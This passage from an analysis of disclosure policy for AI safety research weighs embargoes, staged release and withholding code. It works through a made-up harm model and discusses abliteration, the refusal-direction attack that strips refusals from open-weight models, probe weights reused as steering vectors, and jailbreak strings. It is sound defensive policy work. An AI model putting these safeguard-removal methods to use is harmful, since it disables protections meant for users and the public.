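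Disclosure practice in software has also changed since 2020. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero announced a replacement for its rule giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and that the extra 30 days may now give users a false sense of secrecy. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

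The Linux developers have gone further and now require people to publicly report flaws found with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable version of the Linux kernel, says different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The developer Greg Dahlman fairly objects in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that shortening the embargo doesn't change the fact that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to fix.

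Disclosure deadlines for software are getting shorter mainly because attackers know more, so AI researchers shouldn't adopt them without checking that the same is true of their jailbreak. A month's notice is also useless if the developer has no fix to install. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes a more suitable approach, which is to decide what to release based on how severe a weakness is, whether it carries over to other models and whether anyone can patch it.

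### The cases side by side

| Case | What attackers already had | Who could use the result | Was there a fix? | Could it reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Fine-tuning, which took more work | Anyone with the weights, and more people once tools appeared | Weak ones, two years later | No |
| Persona vectors | Prompts that brought out the same traits | Anyone able to run the model, and developers screening training data | Partly, during training | Only newly trained models |
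| Probes for Gemini and Claude | Trial and error on the live service | Mostly other developers | Retraining and extra detectors | Yes |
| GPT-2 | No public equal for six months | Almost anyone, once the weights were out | A detector that caught about 95% | Only sites that adopted it |
| Nonsense-string jailbreaks | Similar methods and hand-written jailbreaks | Skilled attackers, then anyone with a working string | Only for known strings | Hosted models only |
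| PHP2Shell | Possibly the flaw itself, shortly before the patch | Few people, because it was hard to exploit | Yes | Perhaps half of vulnerable systems |
| H5N1 | No published equivalent | A few well-equipped laboratories, and health officials | Not quickly | No |
| Redesigned toxins | Free design programs | Suppliers at once, and attackers only if they could make a working toxin | Mostly | Suppliers that screen orders |

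Outsiders could have reproduced both the refusal work and the toxin designs quickly and cheaply, but only the toxin designs had a fix that a few companies could apply for everyone.

Entries about what attackers already knew are the least reliable, since attackers rarely announce what they know. They have used some software flaws for months before anyone disclosed them. Authors who say "attackers already know this" usually mean that a skilled person could have found it.

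The table also leaves out how much damage an attack can do. HAWK had no fix either, but nobody depended on it. The possible damage can grow after publication, as it did for the refusal direction when open-weight models became more capable.

### One flaw over a year

A made-up example shows how these factors interact. Suppose that 100 systems share a flaw. Eighty are hosted, and their operators fix them 30 days after learning of it. The other 20 are downloaded copies that nobody ever fixes. Once attackers know the flaw, each unfixed system suffers one unit of harm a day for the rest of the year:

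$$\text{harm} = 80 \times (\text{days of attack on each hosted system}) + 20 \times (\text{days of attack on each copy})$$

If the researcher keeps quiet, attackers find the flaw on their own on day 180.

| What the researcher does | Harm to hosted systems | Harm to copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes on day 0 | 80 × 30 = 2,400 | 20 × 365 = 7,300 | 9,700 |
| Warns the hosts on day 0 and publishes on day 90 | 0 | 20 × 275 = 5,500 | 5,500 |
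| Warns the hosts on day 0 and never publishes | 0 | 20 × 185 = 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Tells nobody | 80 × 30 = 2,400 | 20 × 185 = 3,700 | 6,100 |

The figure of 3,700 units of damage under secrecy applies only if the researcher has told the hosts. If nobody has told them, they learn of the flaw when the attacks begin and need another 30 days to fix it. A warning therefore prevents 2,400 units of damage on the hosted systems, while staying silent after day 90 prevents 1,800 on the copies.

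The result depends heavily on the mix of hosted systems and downloaded copies. If all 100 systems were hosted, a researcher could warn the operators, publish on day 90 and cause no harm. If all 100 were downloaded copies, a warning would fix none of them. Publishing on day 0 would then lead to 36,500 units of harm and publishing on day 90 to 27,500, compared with 18,500 for staying silent.

### When the ranking changes

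Private warnings can leak. If this one leaks on day 10, attackers have 20 days with the hosted systems and 355 with the copies, which comes to 8,700 units. With a probability $p$ of such a leak, the expected harm is

$$5{,}500 + 3{,}200\,p \quad \text{(warn, then publish on day 90)}$$

$$3{,}700 + 5{,}000\,p \quad \text{(warn, never publish)}$$

Telling nobody leads to a loss of 6,100. This is better than warning and publishing if the chance of a leak is above about 19%, and better than warning without publishing if that chance is above 48%. The usual way to reduce the risk of a leak is to tell fewer people. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, after the PHP leak, OpenAI set out a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns first.

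Secrecy is also worth less if attackers find the flaw sooner. If they find it by day 90, publishing on that day does no further harm in this example. If they find it on day 5, as the Linux duplicates suggest they might, warning the hosts and never publishing would still lead to 9,200 units of harm, about 5% less than immediate publication. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for an embargo to work, all of which AI is making harder to meet. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before they find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

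The example has so far left out the defences that publication inspires. Suppose that publication on day 90 leads somebody to build a filter, and that some people who run downloaded copies install it 60 days later. Each protected copy then reduces the total by 215 units. If nine of the 20 copies are protected, the total falls from 5,500 to 3,565, which is slightly better than silence, but if only eight are protected, silence is still better.

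But the filter might have appeared without the paper. If someone had built it 60 days after the secret attacks began, and the same nine copies had installed it, silence would have led to 2,575 units of harm and would again have been the better choice. A defence counts as a benefit of publication only if it wouldn't otherwise have come, or would have come much later. Publication also can't protect copies that attackers run themselves, because attackers won't install the filter.

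Useful defences may be slow to follow an attack paper. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attacks are easier to publish because one surprising failure makes a clear result. Someone proposing a defence must show that it survives every attack they tried, and a later attack can still overturn the claim. Kuo and colleagues' defence against abliteration reduced the attack's success by 10% to 20%. Even if every copy in the example had a defence that cut harm by 20% from the day of publication, the total would be 4,400, still higher than if the method had not been published.

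The best argument for publishing a flaw in open-weight models is therefore that developers can build the next model differently and people can stop relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. The example leaves this out because it covers only a single year. It also leaves out an argument for silence, because it treats one attacker's private discovery as equal to public knowledge, while attacks on a software flaw can multiply once it is public. If private discovery caused half as much harm a day as public knowledge, warning the hosts and never publishing would cause only 1,850 units of harm.

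### What each kind of release prevents and costs

| Choice | What it can prevent | What it costs | Case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Errors that outsiders can't check, and a monopoly on useful tools | Attackers get everything at once | Gemma Scope |
| Staged release | Misuse before anyone has prepared | Delay, wasted if others rebuild or leak the work | GPT-2 |
| Red-team-first publication | Reliance on a weak defence, or an overlooked misuse | Skilled testers and time | SEAM |
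| Withholding code or vectors | Use by people who can't rebuild them | Harder replication | The refusal demonstration |
| Gated access | Anonymous use of the most helpful parts | Administration, delay and unequal access | Redesigned toxins |
| Non-publication | New attackers learning from the paper | Other defenders stay ignorant, and nobody can check the work | Claude's feature dictionaries |

Full release makes the most sense when a tool takes a lot of resources to build and attackers have an easier method, as with Gemma Scope. The case for full release is weaker for the refusal demonstration, because it took few resources to build and was the easier method.

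A staged release works only until someone else can produce the later stages, which took about six months for GPT-2. Staging is more promising when defenders get early access to something expensive to produce. Landolt and colleagues modelled a contest in which attackers need only find and exploit a flaw, while defenders must find it, write a patch, test it and wait about nine weeks for users to install it. When both sides got each new AI model at the same time, attacks became more frequent as the models improved. Attacks fell by about a quarter when defenders got the newest model first.

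In Landolt and colleagues' main example, the best head start was 24 weeks. That is surprisingly close to the 20 or so weeks that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. But the 24-week figure shouldn't be relied on much, because Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each model's abilities from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. Their general result is more believable, since it follows from the defenders having more steps to complete.

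In red-team-first publication, people acting as attackers try to misuse or defeat a safety method before researchers publish it. Barez and colleagues suggest testing safeguards against people who are assumed to know exactly how they work. Such a test would probably have exposed how easily abliteration, an already public method, defeats SEAM. Expert testers can miss other risks, such as how much easier a method makes attacks for amateurs. For the refusal paper, a more useful test would have given a few hobbyists the draft and timed their attempts to misuse the method. Testing also achieves little unless researchers are willing to change what they release.

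Gated access suits material that is hard to recreate and that only a few people need. Grover's team tried a simple version in 2019, letting researchers request the larger models by email, but made the weights public several months later. The scheme for the redesigned toxins is much better organised. Gating is of little use for material that doesn't meet these conditions, such as the prompts in *BioRefusalAudit*.

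Complete silence is hard to justify when somebody could fix the flaw. The case for silence is strongest when the possible harm is severe, no fix exists and others are unlikely to find the same thing. None of the AI cases compared clearly meets all three conditions. For example, the refusal direction had no good fix, but models could do little damage at the time.

### Withholding code when others can rewrite it

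Withholding the refusal demonstration would mainly have slowed down people who couldn't rebuild it or didn't want to spend an evening rebuilding it. How much that matters depends on how many such people there are.

In late 2025 somebody released a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports about 89 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports a similar trend for abliterated models alone, from about 600 on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026.

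The tool accounts for at most about three-quarters of the growth, and less if some of its users would have made their models without it. It produced a little over half of the new models, or roughly 185 a month. About 150 a month were made in other ways, still well above the earlier 89, so the supply of open models or the demand for altered ones must have been growing too. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort the uploads and didn't check its accuracy by hand.

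Still, the method had been public for a year and a half by then. If knowing how it worked had been enough, the tool should have made little difference. Similarly, programs that use altered models began to multiply in mid-2025, before the tool existed, as such models became easier to install on an ordinary computer.

Withholding code can therefore delay people waiting for a convenient version, but only until somebody else writes one. Convenient versions of the refusal direction attack appeared quickly, because many people wanted the result and some enjoyed making it easy to get. Leaving out the 2024 demonstration might have delayed them by a few weeks. An attack on a kind of model that few people use could stay inconvenient for much longer. Researchers who withhold their code should therefore ask who else would want to write it.

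The convenient versions are also hard to remove. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each altered model an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the original leaves copies under other accounts. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged versions, so a platform that wanted to slow the spread could start with accounts like these.

The main drawback of withholding code is that others can't easily check the work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI agents on flaws that weren't yet public. It released anonymised results but withheld the targets, exploit instructions, patches and full records of the runs, and it acknowledged that outsiders can't fully rerun the study. This was sensible because vendors were still dealing with the flaws, and more could be released once patches are out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of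 disclosure so that researchers can show their evidence without giving away a dangerous capability.

Authors who withhold code don't always do so for safety. Of the 54 papers on AI cyberattacks that Happe and Cito reviewed, half released their code or prompts. Authors recognised that their work could be misused in 70% of the papers that released these materials, but in only 44% of those that didn't. Some authors may not have got round to publishing their code.

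### The dispute over publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers were already arguing about publication before the refusal paper. Their main worry then was that understanding how models work would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe.

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) argues that interpretability mostly favours the defender, an idea it borrows from biosecurity. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without requiring anyone to create a dangerous new virus. Research that makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it is certain to create a threat but may never lead to a vaccine. Hobbhahn compares general interpretability tools to the broad vaccine. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, people can act on that at once, but someone who wants a more capable model still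 has to invent the improvement.

Publishing an exploit can leave attackers with less work to do than defenders. The refusal direction gave attackers a working edit immediately, while defenders still had to design a new kind of safety training. Hobbhahn allowed for exceptions to the defender's advantage, writing that there might be almost none in understanding one specific phenomenon very well. A detailed account of refusal fits that description. He suggested sharing risky results only with a select group.

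In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) concluded that no general rule would work. Publication brings in new researchers, invites criticism and lets people build on each other's results. But two papers on building more capable models had already cited an interpretability finding from Anthropic as a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended sharing results that might speed up AI progress with a small trusted circle first, and publishing the rest widely. They also warned that a few papers will have most of the impact, so an author who has published five harmless papers can infer little from them about a sixth, more important one.

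Their list of possible harms leaves out the use of a finding to strip a model's safeguards, and including it changes their advice. They rated probes as fairly low-risk because detecting something rarely leads to a better model, and they thought reporting one more circuit carried very little risk. But an attacker can use a probe's trained weights as a steering vector, and the reported circuit may be the one for refusal. Researchers therefore have to assess separately whether a finding could help improve a model and whether it could help remove its safeguards.

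The people they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought newcomers worried far too much, but he also wrote that most research that could directly cause harm if published was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper likewise thought it was often better to avoid work that was too risky to publish. This is good advice when the danger is clear at the start. But the refusal group, whose project Nanda helped supervise the following winter, set out to explain a mechanism and only later found how easily they could switch it off.

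Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that, ideally, interpretability researchers would form a large community that shared its results freely among members and kept them from everyone else. Members would promise not to use the results to build more capable AI. He said this would take "magic coordination powers". Another contributor noted that organisations had almost no way to share sensitive results in confidence.

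A closed network worked for the DNA suppliers' consortium, whose members were the people who had to install the fix. A closed network of interpretability researchers couldn't have fixed models that people had already downloaded, and secrecy would have lasted only until an outsider ran a fairly cheap experiment. The network would also have shut out useful critics such as Korznikov and colleagues, who relied on Goodfire's public dictionary.

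In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues accept that attackers can use interpretability, but they think this calls for care in how people evaluate and deploy it and doesn't justify restricting the research. Advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attack and defence, and open work lets outsiders repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. Barez and colleagues also advise researchers to hold back detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour "when warranted", and to work with developers on a fix before describing how a deployed model fails.

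A field can be open in general and still withhold a particular result, but the survey doesn't cover when to withhold one. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors can help to decide. Most interpretability papers don't locate a safeguard or provide a way to disable one, so they need no special treatment. For the few that do, it matters whether anyone can fix the affected models and how many more people could attack them after reading the paper. Nanda found that authors are poor at judging how many more people could attack, so someone outside the project should estimate this too.
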